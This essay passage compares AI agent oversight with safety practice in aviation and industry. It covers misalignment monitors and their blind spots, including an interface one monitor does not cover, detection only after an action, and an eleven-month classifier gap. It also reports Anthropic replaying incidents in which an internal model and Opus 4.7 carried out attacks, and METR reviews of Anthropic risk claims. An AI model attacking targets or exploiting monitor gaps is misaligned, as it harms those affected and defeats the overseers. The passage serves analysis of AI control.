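A coding agent can usually stop halfway through a file without hurting anyone. Most office work has a safe state like this, which makes an agent easier to control than an aircraft in flight. Exceptions include an agent partway through moving a database or hedging a trade. Even a safe stop can disrupt useful work. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, there is no general way to resume a conversation that the company's monitor has stopped. False alarms therefore give customers a reason to want a less sensitive monitor.

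Many of an agent's actions are also reversible. Programmers can restore an earlier version of their code, and a firm can keep deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. But nobody can recall customer data once a stranger has copied it. It therefore makes sense to let agents act freely where a mistake is easy to reverse, and to require a delay or a person's approval where it isn't. OpenAI warns that its monitor may detect a problem only after the action is complete, and that stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. The company still recommends human approval for consequential actions because its monitoring can miss problems.

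The greatest advantage may be that developers can replay what an agent did. After Air France 447, investigators could test other pilots in a simulator, but they could not rerun the flight with the same crew and a clearer stall warning. Anthropic did something close to this by restarting its models from chosen points in the incidents and changing the information they received. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped only by chance. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

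Researchers who study older industries rarely get evidence like this, but replays have limits. A model's written reasoning does not always reveal what led to its actions, and there is far too much material for people to read. Anthropic's first scan picked out 9.2 million records for closer review. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years. Anthropic gave the job to Claude, so the search could have the same blind spots as any other AI monitor.

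A second check on an agent is also cheap. By the earlier estimate, a second operator at Texas City would have cost about $500,000 a year. If monitoring adds 20 percent to an agent's computing bill, even a firm that bears a small part of the loss may find that worth paying.

The check has to be switched on, however. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not noticed earlier. The discovery led the company to take more seriously the risk that people would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI notes that its misalignment monitor does not cover requests sent through one of its interfaces. Cheap computing does not solve this problem, which is similar to the one at Buncefield, where the busy tank ran for nine months without a working switch.

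### Why the risk is low for now

METR's review of Anthropic's safety case suggests that these advantages are not the main reason agents have not yet caused a catastrophe. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, in which models act against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

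The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Their judgement is therefore a limited check on Anthropic's claim, but a more independent one than the company's own assessment.

Limited capability is a poor substitute for a safeguard because it stops preventing a catastrophe once a stronger model replaces the weak one. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

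Evaluators also find it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

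METR saw extensive private data for that review, but outsiders cannot check most of the important evidence. In the related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave outsiders with much less to learn from than air accident reports, in which airlines and manufacturers can read in detail why a competitor's aircraft crashed.
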